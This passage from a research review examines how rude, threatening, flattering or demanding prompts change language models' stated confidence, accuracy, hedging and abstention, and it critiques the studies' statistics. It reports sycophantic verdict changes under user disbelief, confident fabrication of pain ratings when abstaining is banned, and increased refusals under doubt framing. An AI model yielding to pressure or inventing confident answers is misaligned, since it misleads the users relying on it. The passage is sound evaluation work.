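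In a small test with GPT-4.1 nano, the researchers drew 16 answers to each question and combined them by vote. A simple majority was right 73% of the time, and weighting each vote by the model's numerical confidence raised this to 78%. The test didn't include any attitude cues, but a cue that made the confidence scores more alike would reduce the benefit of weighting.

Other work suggests that the bunching comes partly from asking for a number. *Different Facets of Verbalised Overconfidence* (2026) had a model rate its certainty on a scale with 5 at the top, express it in words, or choose whether to abstain. In scenarios that called for uncertainty, the model expressed certainty 80% of the time with numbers, 14% in words and 27% with the option to abstain. An insult might therefore change a model's wording while its numerical score stays at the maximum. *Wired for Overconfidence* (2026) traces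 much of this overconfidence to a small set of network components that push the score upward whether or not the answer is right. Altering only ten of them improved calibration considerably.

Larger models may give steadier scores. *Look It Up* (2025) compared two neutral ways of asking GPT-5 and a Claude Sonnet model for their confidence on 100 questions, and found correlations of 0.84 to 0.88 between the two sets of scores. But a correlation can't show whether one wording shifted every score by the same amount, so this check would also miss an insult that raised or lowered all scores equally.

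### A user who says that a true statement is false

Users can also express disbelief in the statement they ask the model to judge. In *AssertBench*, Lee and Chowdhary (2025) tested how models respond when the user gives a verdict first. They used 2,000 true statements from FEVEROUS, a collection of claims that annotators have checked against evidence. Each model saw every statement in three separate conversations. In one, the user added, "I know that this statement is factually correct." In another, the user claimed to know that it was incorrect, and in the neutral version the user said they didn't know. The model then gave a short explanation, a verdict and the probability that its verdict was accurate, from 0 to 100.

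The user flatly contradicts the facts, but without hostility, insults or threats. The prompt forbids ambiguous answers, so the model can express doubt only in its confidence score and explanation.

Lee and Chowdhary measured calibration with a relative of ECE. They used groups of 50 answers with similar confidence, but squared each group's gap before averaging and then took the square root:

$$\text{RMS error}=\sqrt{\sum_b \frac{n_b}{N}\,(\text{conf}_b-\text{acc}_b)^2}$$

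Squaring gives large gaps more weight. With two equal groups and gaps of 0.10 and 0.50, ECE is 0.30 but the root-mean-square (RMS) error is 0.36.

All seven models had their lowest calibration error when the user called the statement correct and their highest when the user called it incorrect, with the neutral version in between. The difference between the best and worst condition was about 15 percentage points for Claude 3.5 Haiku and about 68 for OpenAI's o3-mini. It was generally smaller for the Anthropic models, especially 3.5 Haiku and 3.7 Sonnet, than for the OpenAI models. Several newer generations have since replaced all seven.

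A 68-point spread in calibration error can arise without any change in the model's stated confidence, although Lee and Chowdhary interpret it as a loss of reliability under social pressure. Because every statement was true, the error changes with accuracy even if confidence stays the same. Suppose a model always accepts the user's verdict and always states 90% confidence. When the user calls the statements correct, the model gets all of them right, and its calibration error is 10 points. When the user calls them incorrect, it gets all of them wrong, and the error is 90 points, which makes the spread 80 points.

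O3-mini behaved somewhat like this imaginary model. Lee and Chowdhary report that its accuracy rose by over 35% when the user called the statement correct and fell by nearly 30% when the user called it incorrect. If these are percentage points, accuracy differed by about 65 points between the two conditions, which could produce nearly all of the spread. The model's stated confidence clearly didn't fall as much as its accuracy, but the spread doesn't show that the user's disbelief changed that confidence. Equal numbers of true and false statements would have helped, because the imaginary model would then have been right half the time in both conditions, with the same calibration error.

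Claude 3.5 Haiku's accuracy, by contrast, rose above the neutral level whichever verdict the user gave. Lee and Chowdhary suggest that any claim by the user led it to re-evaluate the statement. Another possibility is that it called too many statements false when the user said they didn't know.

The experiment is more informative about whether confidence predicts resistance to the user. In the neutral version, o3-mini averaged about 89% confidence on statements for which it later gave both users the same verdict, and about 71% on those where its verdict depended on the user. Claude 3.5 Sonnet averaged 81% and 78%. GPT-4o mini showed the reverse pattern, with about 71% confidence where its verdict was stable and 76% where it wasn't. So for most of these models, confidence tended to be lower, sometimes only slightly, on statements where the user's opinion could change the verdict.

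Lee and Chowdhary also found that six of the seven models gave more consistent verdicts on statements they had misjudged in the neutral version. They compare this to the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people with little knowledge overestimate their ability. But misjudging a true statement means calling it false, so the models may instead have been more consistent on statements they judged false.

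### Wrong suggestions, praise and doubt in other models

No published experiment appears to pair insults or threats with confidence scores on the leading models of 2026. Dobariya and Kumar ran a similar experiment with threatening prompts on the somewhat older Gemini 2.5 models, but they recorded only accuracy. One of their prompts combines disbelief with a threat by expressing little confidence in the model and adding that it probably won't exist tomorrow.

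The best evidence on newer systems concerns polite but wrong suggestions. In *Sycophancy in Large Language Models in Oral and Maxillofacial Radiology*, Geduk, Çapar and Hasırcı (2026) gave 200 diagnostic cases in Turkish to ChatGPT-5.3, Gemini 3, Grok 4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and DeepSeek V3.2, with extended reasoning switched off. They presented every case to each model in three separate sessions: one with only the case, one adding that the finding was "thought to be associated with" a particular wrong diagnosis, and one attributing the same diagnosis to a specialist. The models gave a diagnosis and a confidence from 0 to 100.

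Unlike Lee and Chowdhary, Geduk and colleagues report confidence and accuracy separately:

| | Case only | Specialist's wrong diagnosis | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean stated confidence | 89.6% | 76.7% | −12.9 points |
| Accuracy | 58.8% | 35.5% | −23.3 points |
| Overconfidence | 30.8 points | 41.2 points | +10.4 points |
| ECE | 0.309 | 0.412 | +0.103 |

Here stated confidence fell sharply, but calibration still got worse because accuracy fell further. Gemini's accuracy halved, from 65% to 32.5%, while DeepSeek's fell 15.5 points to 44%, the highest final accuracy of the five models.

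Confidence was also no longer higher for correct diagnoses than for incorrect ones. When the prompt contained only the case, the difference was about 3.5 points in favor of correct diagnoses, after adjustment for other factors. When the prompt included the specialist's wrong diagnosis, the difference was −0.4 points, indistinguishable from zero.

The fall in confidence contrasts with the small rises that Zhang and colleagues measured. Unlike an insult or a remark about a toaster, a specialist's opinion is relevant to the answer, so a model that gives it any weight should become less sure of a conflicting diagnosis. But the experiments differ in their models, tasks and scales, so the contrast is only suggestive. Many of the scores after the specialist's suggestion are also for a new diagnosis rather than the original one, and each model answered each case only once per condition.

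Naderi, Atf and colleagues (2025) also found that emotional prompts inflated stated confidence. Their paper, *Evaluating Prompt Engineering Techniques for Accuracy and Confidence Elicitation in Medical LLMs*, tested five models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3, on Persian medical board questions. An emotional prompt needn't be hostile, though; it can be an appeal to how much the answer matters. Asking the models to reason step by step also led to overconfidence, even as it improved accuracy, so, as with the toaster, a prompt change with no emotional content moved confidence in the same direction.

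Comments on the model's ability might affect confidence differently from comments on the question. Telling a model that it knows nothing about logic is a little like asking it to answer as a layperson, and *Do Language Models Mirror Human Confidence?* reports that assigned roles shift stated confidence in line with stereotypes, including those about race, gender and age. If belittling remarks work the same way, they should lower stated confidence, but Zhang and colleagues did not find this effect for criticism as a whole.

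*Study of Output and Behavior of LLMs Using Confidence Framing* (Parrilla, 2026), a master's thesis at Embry-Riddle Aeronautical University, compares praise, inflated roles and wording meant to induce doubt. The experiment had 1,080 trials with six models on factual, logical, coding and cybersecurity tasks. Language that boosted confidence made replies more assertive. It also made replies from the larger commercial models less factually reliable and worse calibrated, but it improved calibration in small models. If the trials were evenly divided, each model had only 45 per type of task across all framings, so the opposite effects on calibration in large and small models need to be replicated in a larger experiment.

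Doubt had its clearest effect on refusals, which rose from 43.3% to 71.1% in the cybersecurity tasks when the prompt induced doubt. Parrilla attributes this to the models' safety training, so these refusals are probably not admissions of ignorance, but they still complicate comparisons of confidence. If 100 prompts produce 57 answers under one framing and 29 under another, the two confidence averages cover different sets of questions unless the researcher includes only those the model answered both times.

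## Rude and threatening prompts: effects on accuracy

Researchers have measured how tone affects accuracy far more often than how it affects confidence. Their results matter for calibration because if accuracy falls while stated confidence stays the same, overconfidence rises. None of them asked the models how sure they were, though one counted words that express certainty.

### Insults before multiple-choice questions

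*Should We Respect LLMs?* (Yin et al., 2024) tested eight levels of politeness on models that are now long out of date. According to Dobariya and Kumar's summary, the rudest level, which included the line "Answer this question you scumbag!", made GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 70B less accurate. GPT-4 showed no steady trend. It scored 76.5% at the rudest level and 75.8% at the politest, and its worst and best scores, 73.9% and 79.1%, came at two neighboring levels in between.

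In October 2025, Dobariya and Kumar reported that GPT-4o answered more accurately when prompts were rude. They had ChatGPT write 50 multiple-choice questions on mathematics, history and science, and asked GPT-4o to reply with only a letter. They put prefixes before the questions, ranging from very polite, such as "Would you be so kind as to solve the following question?", to very rude, such as "Hey gofer, figure this out." Over ten runs, average accuracy rose from 80.8% for very polite prompts to 82.2% for neutral ones and 84.8% for very rude ones. Quiroz-Gutierrez reported the result in the *Fortune* article *Being mean to ChatGPT can boost its accuracy*, along with the researchers' warnings about the small sample.

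A four-point gap on a 50-question test is a difference of two questions. The statistical tests compared the ten runs, and every run used the same 50 questions, so a low p-value shows only that the gap was consistent across runs on those questions. If the two tones gave different results on only two questions, with the rude prompts doing better on both, an exact test that treats the questions as the sample would give a p-value of 0.5.

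The gap between very rude and very polite prompts also nearly disappeared when Dobariya and Kumar repeated the test on GPT-4o in February 2026. Very polite prompts scored 82.2% and very rude ones 82.6%, while neutral prompts scored lowest, at 80.4%. On the same questions, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite showed a similar pattern, scoring 84% with neutral prompts, 90% with very polite ones and 92% with very rude ones. The neutral prompts again had no prefix, so the extra words may have mattered more than their tone.

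In *Does Tone Change the Answer?*, Cai, Shen and colleagues (2025) tested GPT-4o mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 4 Scout on 1,446 questions from six subjects of a standard knowledge test. They ran each question ten times in each tone. The very rude prompts began with "You poor creature, do you even know how to solve this?" In 36 comparisons with neutral and very polite prompts, the very rude prompts led to lower accuracy in 27, higher accuracy in 5 and equal accuracy in 4. Each very rude score appears in two comparisons, so the 36 results aren't independent.

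Only three of the 36 differences were statistically significant, all of them between neutral and very rude prompts. Very rude prompts lowered accuracy in philosophy by 3.1 points for GPT-4o mini and by 3.2 points for Llama, and lowered Llama's accuracy in law by 1.9 points. With 36 tests and no correction for multiple comparisons, chance alone would produce about two significant results on average. GPT-4o mini also lost 2.1 points in philosophy when the prompt was very polite, so part of its drop with very rude prompts may come from having any prefix at all. Cai and colleagues name calibration error as a measure for future work.

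### Threats, flattery and written reasoning

The 570-question experiment by Dobariya and Kumar, published in May 2026, produced the largest losses. Its threats, which also insult the model, lowered GPT-5-nano's accuracy from 82% to 71%. Dobariya and Kumar's later paper, *Understanding Tone-Dependent Inference Cost in Large Language Models*, used the same four models and again drew 570 questions from the same test, but told the models to reason step by step before answering. The table shows the change in accuracy from the neutral version, in percentage points.

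| Model | Very rude, first experiment | Threat, first experiment | Very rude, with written reasoning | Threat, with written reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | −0.1 | −2.1 | +0.3 | +0.9 |
| GPT-5-nano | −4.4 | −11.1 | +0.6 | +0.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.6 | +1.3 | −2.4 | −1.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | −3.9 | −6.7 | −2.3 | −1.2 |

The effect of a threat changed direction between the two experiments in three of the four models. Written reasoning may have kept threats from lowering GPT-5-nano's accuracy in the second experiment, but that experiment also used new threats and gave the neutral version a prefix of similar length, and any of these changes could be responsible. The first experiment doesn't show that threats generally make GPT-5-nano less accurate or Gemini 2.5 Flash more accurate.

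The improvement in Gemini 2.5 Flash was doubtful, because in the first experiment its accuracy was higher with all six kinds of prefix than with none, and only 0.7 points higher with threats than with very polite requests. Friendly prompts can also lower accuracy. Flattery that called the model the greatest of human inventions lowered Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite's accuracy by 10.4 points, more than threats did.

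Tone affected the length of answers more than their accuracy. *Understanding Tone-Dependent Inference Cost in Large Language Models* reports that accuracy varied by less than three points across the seven tones for every model, but that the shortest average answers were 13% to 44% shorter than the longest, depending on the model. However, the rude prefix included an order not to "give any extra text", and the very rude one demanded an answer without commentary, so a short answer could be a response to the instruction rather than the rudeness.

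Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite answered 25 questions incorrectly after the rude prefix but not after the neutral one. On about 20 of them, it chose a plausible wrong option, often after taking a shortcut in its reasoning. For example, on a physics problem about a launch from a moving truck, it dismissed the truck's speed as irrelevant after the rude prefix. After the neutral prefix, it worked through the calculus and got the problem right, in an answer more than 20 times as long. But its answers were on average 35% longer after the rude prefix, so brevity can't explain its lower accuracy overall.

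### Anger with no insult to the model

In *The Role of Emotional Stimuli and Intensity*, Patel, Liang and colleagues (2026) added expressions of anger, from mild annoyance to fury in capital letters, to factual questions. GPT-4o mini's average score fell from 0.9300 to 0.9291 when a model had written the angry text, and from 0.9200 to 0.9191 when people had. Scores without emotional text varied from 0.89 to 0.93 across the study's comparisons, a range about forty times as large as either drop. The researchers ran no significance tests, and GPT-4o mini both wrote most of the prompts and answered them.

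*Do Emotions in Prompts Matter?* tested intensity more directly, with prefixes that ran from "I am angry" to "I am extremely angry" before medical questions. All three models stayed close to their accuracy with neutral prompts, with at most a mild downward trend. On grade-school mathematics problems, a longer angry sentence before the question lowered accuracy in four models by 0.2 to 1.8 points. Paraphrasing the angry prompt lowered accuracy in the same models by 1.6 to 2.5 points.

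Dokme, Reichman and Heck (2026), in *TEMPER*, tried to separate the effect of emotion from that of rewording. They trained a small model to rewrite 900 mathematics and science problems in six emotional tones while keeping every number and relationship. In one original problem, Elvis drives west for five hours at 18 miles per hour, then east for eight, and the solver must work out how far he is from home. In the disgusted version, he drives for "a disgusting 5 hours" and then "another revolting 8 hours". A small Qwen model correctly answered 54 miles for the original, but gave 234, the total distance driven, for the disgusted version.

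Across 18 models, angry rewriting lowered accuracy by 2.6 points on average and disgusted rewriting by 6.4. Unemotional paraphrases of similar length had no consistent effect. When the researchers turned the emotional problems back into neutral prose, the models solved about 70% of the ones they had missed because of the emotional rewriting. This is good evidence that the emotional text itself caused some of the errors, though perhaps not because it was emotional. Rewrites with gross details but no emotional words lowered accuracy by about 3.5 points, so vivid content may distract the model from the numbers.

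GPT-5.4, the newest model tested, lost only 0.3 to 1.2 points averaged over the six emotions, depending on the question set. Dokme and colleagues chose the rewrite of each problem that differed most from the original wording, which may have enlarged the effects. The anger is about teachers, journeys and exam scores, and none of it is directed at the model, so the experiment is better evidence about emotional problem statements than about abuse.

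Some studies of politeness don't measure accuracy. *No Universal Courtesy* (2026) rates 22,500 pairs of prompts and responses in three languages on eight qualities, including clarity, depth and conciseness. Polite prompts improved average quality by up to 11%, though not in every language or model. A clear, detailed answer can still be wrong, so researchers can't calculate overconfidence from these ratings.

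### The claim that threats improve answers

Google co-founder Sergey Brin brought the idea that threats help to a wide audience. According to The Singju Post's *Transcript of Sergey Brin's Interview at All-In Live from Miami*, he told a podcast audience that "all models tend to do better if you threaten them" and mentioned physical violence, but offered no data. MediaPost's *Google's Brin Claims AI Works Better When Threatened* adds that he gave kidnapping as an example.

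*Analysis of Threat-Based Manipulation in Large Language Models* (Samancioglu, 2025) measured features such as length and vocabulary in 3,390 responses from Claude, GPT-4 and Gemini, but did not check whether the answers were correct. It reports improvements of up to 1,336%, but that figure refers to formal language in Claude's answers about policy, not to accuracy. The study's "threats" also include an urgent deadline and a reminder that the model is the expert, neither of which is hostile.

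One study counted certainty words in Claude's answers. When the prompt called Claude the expert on a policy question, the share of these words fell by 78%, but the answers also became 173% longer. If the number of certainty words had stayed the same, the extra length alone would have cut their share by 63%, so it could explain most of the fall.

A team at the Wharton School gave Brin's claim a proper test. Meincke, Mollick and colleagues (2025), in *I’ll pay you or I’ll kill you*, tried a plain prompt and eight variations on Gemini 1.5 Flash, Gemini 2.0 Flash, GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini and o4-mini. Four of the variations were threats:

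- "If you get this wrong, I will punch you!"
- "If you get this wrong, I will kick a puppy!"
- "If you get this wrong, I will report you to HR!"
- An email saying that the model would be shut down and replaced unless it answered correctly in all 100 trials.

The other prompts were offers of a thousand-dollar or trillion-dollar tip, a plea that the answer mattered to the user's career, and a story in which the model needed money for its mother's cancer treatment. The threats, unlike those in the 570-question experiment, did not include insults.

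The researchers used all 198 questions in GPQA Diamond, a science test on which people with doctorates in the relevant field score about 65%, and 100 hard engineering questions with ten options each from MMLU-Pro. They ran every question 25 times with every prompt, for a total of 4,950 answers per prompt and model on GPQA Diamond alone.

On GPQA, 5 of the 40 comparisons with the plain prompt were significant, and on MMLU-Pro 10 of the 40 were. That is more than the two in 40 expected by chance, but the effects were mostly small and followed no useful pattern. The main exceptions were on MMLU-Pro, where the cancer story raised Gemini 2.0 Flash's score by almost 10 points and the shutdown email sharply lowered the scores of both Gemini models. No threat reliably improved accuracy. The result refutes Brin's claim about "all models", but all five models tested are now old, so it doesn't show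 how the leading models of late 2026 respond.

The Gemini models often discussed the email instead of answering the question. Accuracy alone doesn't distinguish wrong answers from missing ones, so the email may not have made the models worse at engineering.

### What a flat average can hide

Although the averages barely moved, Meincke and colleagues found large changes on single questions. Compared with the plain prompt, accuracy rose by 36 percentage points on one GPQA question and fell by 28 on another. On MMLU-Pro, the largest changes were a rise of 28 points and a fall of 35. The average can stay flat despite such changes because gains on some questions offset losses on others.

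The question is how many of these changes are real. Suppose a model has probability $p$ of answering a question correctly, whatever the prompt. The standard error of the difference between two sets of 25 trials is

$$\text{SE}=\sqrt{\frac{2p(1-p)}{25}}$$

which is 0.14 when $p$ is 0.5. A rise of 36 points is about two and a half standard errors, and a change that large in either direction has a probability of about 1.5%. On a question chosen in advance, it would be fairly good evidence of an effect.

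But the 36-point rise is the largest of many differences, since GPQA's 198 questions, eight variations and five models allow 7,920 comparisons with the plain prompt. If each model had a 50% chance of answering correctly on just 20 of the questions, those questions would account for 800 comparisons, and chance alone would produce about 12 changes of at least 36 points among them. Sampling noise and the selection of extreme results could therefore explain the whole range. Rerunning the questions with the most extreme changes would help show whether the effects are real, because chance differences would mostly disappear.

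The same problem affects the subject-level results of Dobariya and Kumar. Gemini 2.5 Flash's overall accuracy varied by only 1.3 points across tones, but by 18 to 23 points in the most sensitive subjects, such as professional law and formal logic. Each subject had ten questions, so those gaps amount to about two questions. Each gap is also the difference between the highest and lowest of seven scores, and these subjects are the most variable of 57.

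Noise doesn't explain all of these differences, though. In an earlier report, *Prompt Engineering is Complicated and Contingent* (2025), the Wharton team ran each question 100 times per prompt and compared "please" with "I order you". GPT-4o's accuracy on individual questions differed by up to 60 points between the two wordings, though the differences again balanced out across the test. With 100 trials per prompt, the standard error of the difference is at most 7 points, so a 60-point difference is more than eight standard errors. Wording can clearly change a model's chance of answering a particular question correctly, but it is less certain that threats do so as strongly.

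It may be possible to predict some of these changes. *Do Emotions in Prompts Matter?* describes a small network trained to choose one of six emotional prefixes for each question. On five sets of questions, its choices did at least as well as the average fixed emotion, and often better. But a network that had only learned which emotion worked best on each set would also beat that average, so the result doesn't prove that the network could tell which emotion would help with which question.

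If the changes are real, they can worsen calibration on individual questions without affecting average accuracy or expected calibration error. Suppose a model answers each of two questions correctly 60% of the time, and its stated confidence is always 60%. After a threat, its stated confidence is still 60%, but its accuracy rises to 95% on the first question and falls to 25% on the second. The model is then underconfident by 35 points on the first question and overconfident by 35 on the second. Average accuracy is still 60%, and because both questions fall in the same confidence group, the expected calibration error is still zero.

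The Brier score doesn't reveal the change either. It averages 0.24 before and after the threat because, when confidence is fixed, it depends only on average accuracy. If the model's confidence had changed to match its accuracy of 95% and 25%, the score would have improved to 0.12. To detect the problem, researchers would have to run each question many times in each tone and record the stated confidence every time.

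## Demands for a definite answer and threatened penalties: effects on hedging and abstention

A hostile message may also order the model to stop hedging or threaten a penalty for mistakes. Researchers have tested both, but in firm, civil language, so their results concern instructions and stated penalties rather than hostile tone.

### Commands to drop qualifiers

*Demands Are All You Need* (2026) tests the effect of demanding a definite answer from GPT-4o mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. The author wrote 50 objective questions, such as who wrote *Hamlet*, and 50 subjective ones, such as whether remote work is better than office work. Each model answered three versions of every question once, for a total of 900 responses. The plain version contained only the question, the gentle version also invited the model to share caveats and nuances, and the commanding version added, "I need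 a straight answer. No maybes, no qualifiers, just tell me."

GPT-4o mini then scored the hedging in each response from 0, for none, to 4, for a response dominated by uncertainty.

| Version | Objective questions | Subjective questions |
|---|---|---|
| Gentle | 0.81 | 2.38 |
| Plain | 0.07 | 1.59 |
| Commanding | 0.00 | 0.43 |

The drop from 2.38 to 0.43 overstates the effect of the command, because the gentle version included a request for caveats, which the judge counted as hedging. Compared with the plain question, the command lowered hedging by 1.16 points on subjective questions and by 0.07 on objective ones. On objective questions, nearly all of the drop from the gentle version to the command came from removing the request for caveats.

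The choice of baseline also changes how the models compare. Claude Haiku 4.5's score fell the most from the gentle version to the command, by 1.73 points, and the author describes the model as the most responsive to commands. But from the plain question to the command, its score fell by 0.63 points, compared with 0.67 for GPT-4o mini and 0.55 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Claude's total drop was larger because it hedged more when the user invited it to.

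The scores are rough. The judge was one of the three models under test, and it agreed exactly with a human rater on 67 of 100 sampled responses. It was within one point on 92, but one point is a wide margin on a scale where many responses score 0. It also counted useful information as hedging, giving a 1 to a response that said water boils at 100°C at sea level but that the figure varies with atmospheric pressure. The experiment collected only one response per model, question and version, so it can't show how much the score for a single question varies by chance.

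More importantly, the author didn't check whether the answers were correct or ask the models how confident they were. The models mostly followed the request to drop qualifiers, which they could do without becoming more certain. For example, when the author asked for the best programming language for beginners, the models recommended Python in all three versions. The gentle version produced the phrase "often depends on their goals" and a mention of JavaScript, while the command produced a flat statement that Python is best.

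Even if the command changed only the model's style, a user who sees only the prose would lose information about how likely each answer is to be right. Before the command, "probably" might have distinguished answers that were 60% likely to be right from those that were 99% likely, but afterwards both would read the same.

In one response after the command, Claude Haiku 4.5 answered that eating meat is unethical, then added that it had removed the qualifiers because the user asked for none and that doing so was misleading. The judge scored this response 3. None of the other 899 responses contained such a remark, although Gemini 2.5 Flash sometimes explained that it would not follow the command.

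Even a request for a short reply can reduce abstention. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* tested 12 versions of four small open-weight models on factual questions, with a rule to abstain if the answer was less than 75% likely to be right. On average they abstained on 20% of the questions, but on only 9% when the prompt also asked for brevity. One model trained to abstain for the study answered about 1% of the questions under this rule, but more than 93% when the prompt included "Keep your reply to a few words." A user who snaps at a model to be brief might therefore get answers that the model would otherwise have withheld, even if the hostile tone itself has no effect.

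### A demand for a number when there is no evidence

Abstention is clearly the right response only when the model couldn't know the answer, and for most questions researchers can't prove that. *Refusal Is Not Robustness* (De and Pavuluri, 2026) studies a case where they nearly can. It uses recordings of 51 people who held one hand in cold or warm water while reading standard sentences aloud, such as "The birch canoe slid on the smooth planks." The speakers also rated their pain from 1 to 10 at intervals.

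The sentences had nothing to do with pain, and their order was random. To check that the transcripts contained no information about pain, De and Pavuluri trained one simple classifier on the sound of the voice and another on the words. The sound classifier distinguished pain from no pain slightly better than chance, with an AUROC of 0.62, while the word classifier did no better than chance, at 0.49. A language model that receives only the transcript therefore has no basis for a pain rating.

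Seven models received such transcripts and had to return a pain score or an abstention, with a confidence from 0 to 1. With ordinary prompts, six abstained at least 99% of the time, and Llama 3.1 8B abstained 91% of the time. De and Pavuluri then told the models that a doctor needed a rating immediately and that "Refusing or abstaining is not an option in this workflow." They wrote three versions of this demand and tried each on 51 transcripts, one per speaker.

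The last column of the results table shows the share of all trials in which the model gave a pain score with a confidence of at least 0.7. De and Pavuluri call this confident fabrication.

| Model | Abstention: mean (range across wordings) | Mean confidence when it answered | Confident fabrication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.97 (0.92–1.00) | 0.17 | 0.00 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.96 (0.90–1.00) | 0.17 | 0.00 |
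| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.72 (0.29–1.00) | 0.16 | 0.00 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.59 (0.14–0.92) | 0.63 | 0.15 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.57 (0.18–1.00) | 0.27 | 0.01 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.37 (0.29–0.45) | 0.77 | 0.53 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.15 (0.00–0.45) | 0.76 | 0.76 |

GPT-5.2 and GPT-4o mini abstained about equally often, but their answers differed greatly in quality. When GPT-5.2 obeyed the demand and gave a number, its average confidence was 0.27, low enough for a doctor to see that the number was unreliable. Gemini 2.5 Flash and Llama 3.1 8B usually attached high confidence to invented scores. In one case, a model given a transcript containing the words "10 inches" returned a pain score of 10 with a confidence of 1.0.

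Speakers were at pain level 1 in 46.9% of the recordings, so a model that always guessed 1 would be right about 47% of the time, and no model could do better using the transcript alone. If the 51 test transcripts are typical of the recordings, Gemini 2.5 Flash's average confidence of 0.77 was at least about 30 percentage points too high. The four models with average confidence between 0.16 and 0.27 mostly gave the lowest pain score, so their confidence may have been too low.

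Good calibration on easier material didn't predict which models would fabricate. When the speaker said the pain rating aloud in the transcript, all seven models read it correctly at least 94% of the time, with an ECE of 0.10 or less. Gemini 2.5 Flash was better calibrated on that task (ECE 0.04) than Claude Sonnet 4.6, but Claude Sonnet 4.6 never fabricated confidently when the doctor demanded an answer.

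GPT-5.2's abstention rate depended heavily on the exact wording of the demand. The model abstained on 18% of the transcripts after one version and on all of them after another. De and Pavuluri stress that the other two versions didn't reproduce the large drop, but the mean of 0.57 across the three versions implies that the remaining one led to abstention on only about 53%, still far below the 100% that GPT-5.2 reached with ordinary prompts. A test with a single version could have made GPT-5.2 look either completely reliable or among the worst models.

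Which models failed also depended on the kind of pressure. When the user instead guessed that the speaker's pain was about 8 out of 10 and asked for a number, Gemini 2.5 Flash's rate of confident fabrication was only 0.10, while GPT-4o mini's rose to 0.42 and Llama 3.1 8B's to 0.99.

The doctor's demand combines urgency, authority and a ban on abstaining, and no condition tests these separately. The ban alone might explain the lower abstention, because a model that follows instructions has to give a number. But it doesn't explain a confidence of 0.77, since the demand didn't ask for high confidence. The experiment contains no insults, so it doesn't test whether an abusive doctor would get more invented scores than a courteous one.

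### A threat as a stated cost

Most threats leave the cost of a mistake vague, including those that Meincke and colleagues tested for their effect on accuracy. A scoring rule makes the cost exact. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong one loses $L$ points, and abstaining earns nothing. A model whose answer has probability $p$ of being right should answer only if its expected score is above zero:

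$$p-(1-p)L>0 \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad p>\frac{L}{1+L}$$

If a correct answer earns 1 point and abstaining earns 0, a model that loses 1 point for a wrong answer should answer only when it is more than 50% confident. A penalty of 4 points raises this threshold to 80%, and a penalty of 100 raises it to 99%. At 70% confidence, the expected score for answering is 0.4 points when the penalty is 1 and -0.5 when it is 4.

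A higher penalty should therefore make the model abstain more often but, like any other threat, leave its confidence alone.

*Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* tested this with ten models, including GPT-5-mini, Gemini 3 Flash and DeepSeek-V3.2, and penalties ranging from 0.1 to 100 points. The questions came from Humanity's Last Exam (a very hard expert-level test), GPQA Diamond and a set of grade-school mathematics problems. The prompt stated the scoring rule and asked for a confidence score, but the model had to work out the threshold itself.

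As the penalty rose, the models' stated confidence rightly stayed about the same, but their abstention rate also barely changed. On Humanity's Last Exam, GPT-5-nano's stated confidence averaged 51% when the penalty was 10 or more, while the threshold for answering was at least 91%. It should have abstained on nearly every question, but its decisions about whether to answer matched the rule only 19% of the time. Telling the models to use their confidence to decide whether to abstain made almost no difference.

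The researchers then applied the threshold themselves, discarding every answer whose stated confidence fell below it. They divided scores by $1+L$ to make different penalties comparable. On the hard questions, GPT-5-nano's score rose from −0.69 to about zero, the same as abstaining every time. GPT-4.1-mini's score rose from −0.85 to −0.17, which shows that it had answered some questions even when its stated confidence was below the threshold. It still lost points because its stated confidence was far too high, averaging 91% with an ECE of 0.84, so many wrong answers passed the threshold.

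An overconfident model can therefore score well on a measure of whether models follow their own confidence. A model that always states 100% confidence and always answers would match the rule perfectly at any penalty, however often it was wrong. On these questions, Gemini 2.5 Flash's decisions matched the rule most often, at 62%, even though its expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.73.

### When an instructed threshold works

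Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, reached a more favorable conclusion with GPT-4o, Gemma 3 27B, DeepSeek 671B and Qwen 80B. They first asked 1,000 factual questions with four options and no way to abstain, and used the probabilities of the options to measure internal confidence in each answer. To correct for overconfidence, they divided the logits by a constant that minimized the expected calibration error (ECE) on a separate set of questions.

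Next, they added a fifth option for abstaining and told the models that it was "better to be safe than sorry." GPT-4o abstained on 57% of the questions and got 69% of the rest right, compared with 64% of the full set when it had to answer every question. Internal confidence from the first round predicted abstention far better than question difficulty did. GPT-4o abstained about half the time when its confidence was 77%, more often below that and less often above it.

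In the final round, the researchers gave the threshold directly. The models had to estimate silently how likely their answer was to be right, give it if the estimate was above $T$ percent, and choose option 5 if it was below. As $T$ rose from 0 to 100, GPT-4o abstained more and more often. Leaving out a small adjustment for difficulty, the fitted rule was

$$T_{50}=1.80\,c-97.6$$

where $c$ is GPT-4o's internal confidence in percent and $T_{50}$ is the threshold at which it abstained half the time. A model that followed the instruction exactly would have $T_{50}=c$. When GPT-4o's internal confidence was 80%, $T_{50}$ was only about 46%, so it abstained on many questions that it should have answered. As *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* points out, GPT-4o abstained on 47% of the questions even when the threshold was 10%, although a blind guess among four options has a 25% chance of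 being right. The instruction clearly changed its behavior, but GPT-4o didn't follow it accurately.

The same prompt failed with Gemma, which abstained on fewer than 5% of the questions until the threshold reached 80%. Kumaran and colleagues had another model write 20 paraphrases of it and chose the one that made Gemma abstain on every question at a threshold of 100%. They also left Llama 3.1 70B out of the analysis because it had abstained on only 4% of the questions in the second round. Their results show only that some models can follow a threshold when given a suitable prompt.

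This selection may explain part of the conflict with the flat abstention rates under penalties, but the tasks also differed. A model given a penalty of 4 has to convert it into a threshold of 80% before comparing it with its confidence, whereas Kumaran and colleagues supplied the 80%. *Answer, Refuse, or Guess?* (Wu, Tam and colleagues, 2025) tested the conversion alone and showed that models can do it. A right answer earned nothing and a wrong one lost a point, so answering could never gain points. In a pure gamble with no question to answer, models declined 93% to 99% of the time. Under the same rule, they declined GPQA questions only 6% to 42% of the time.

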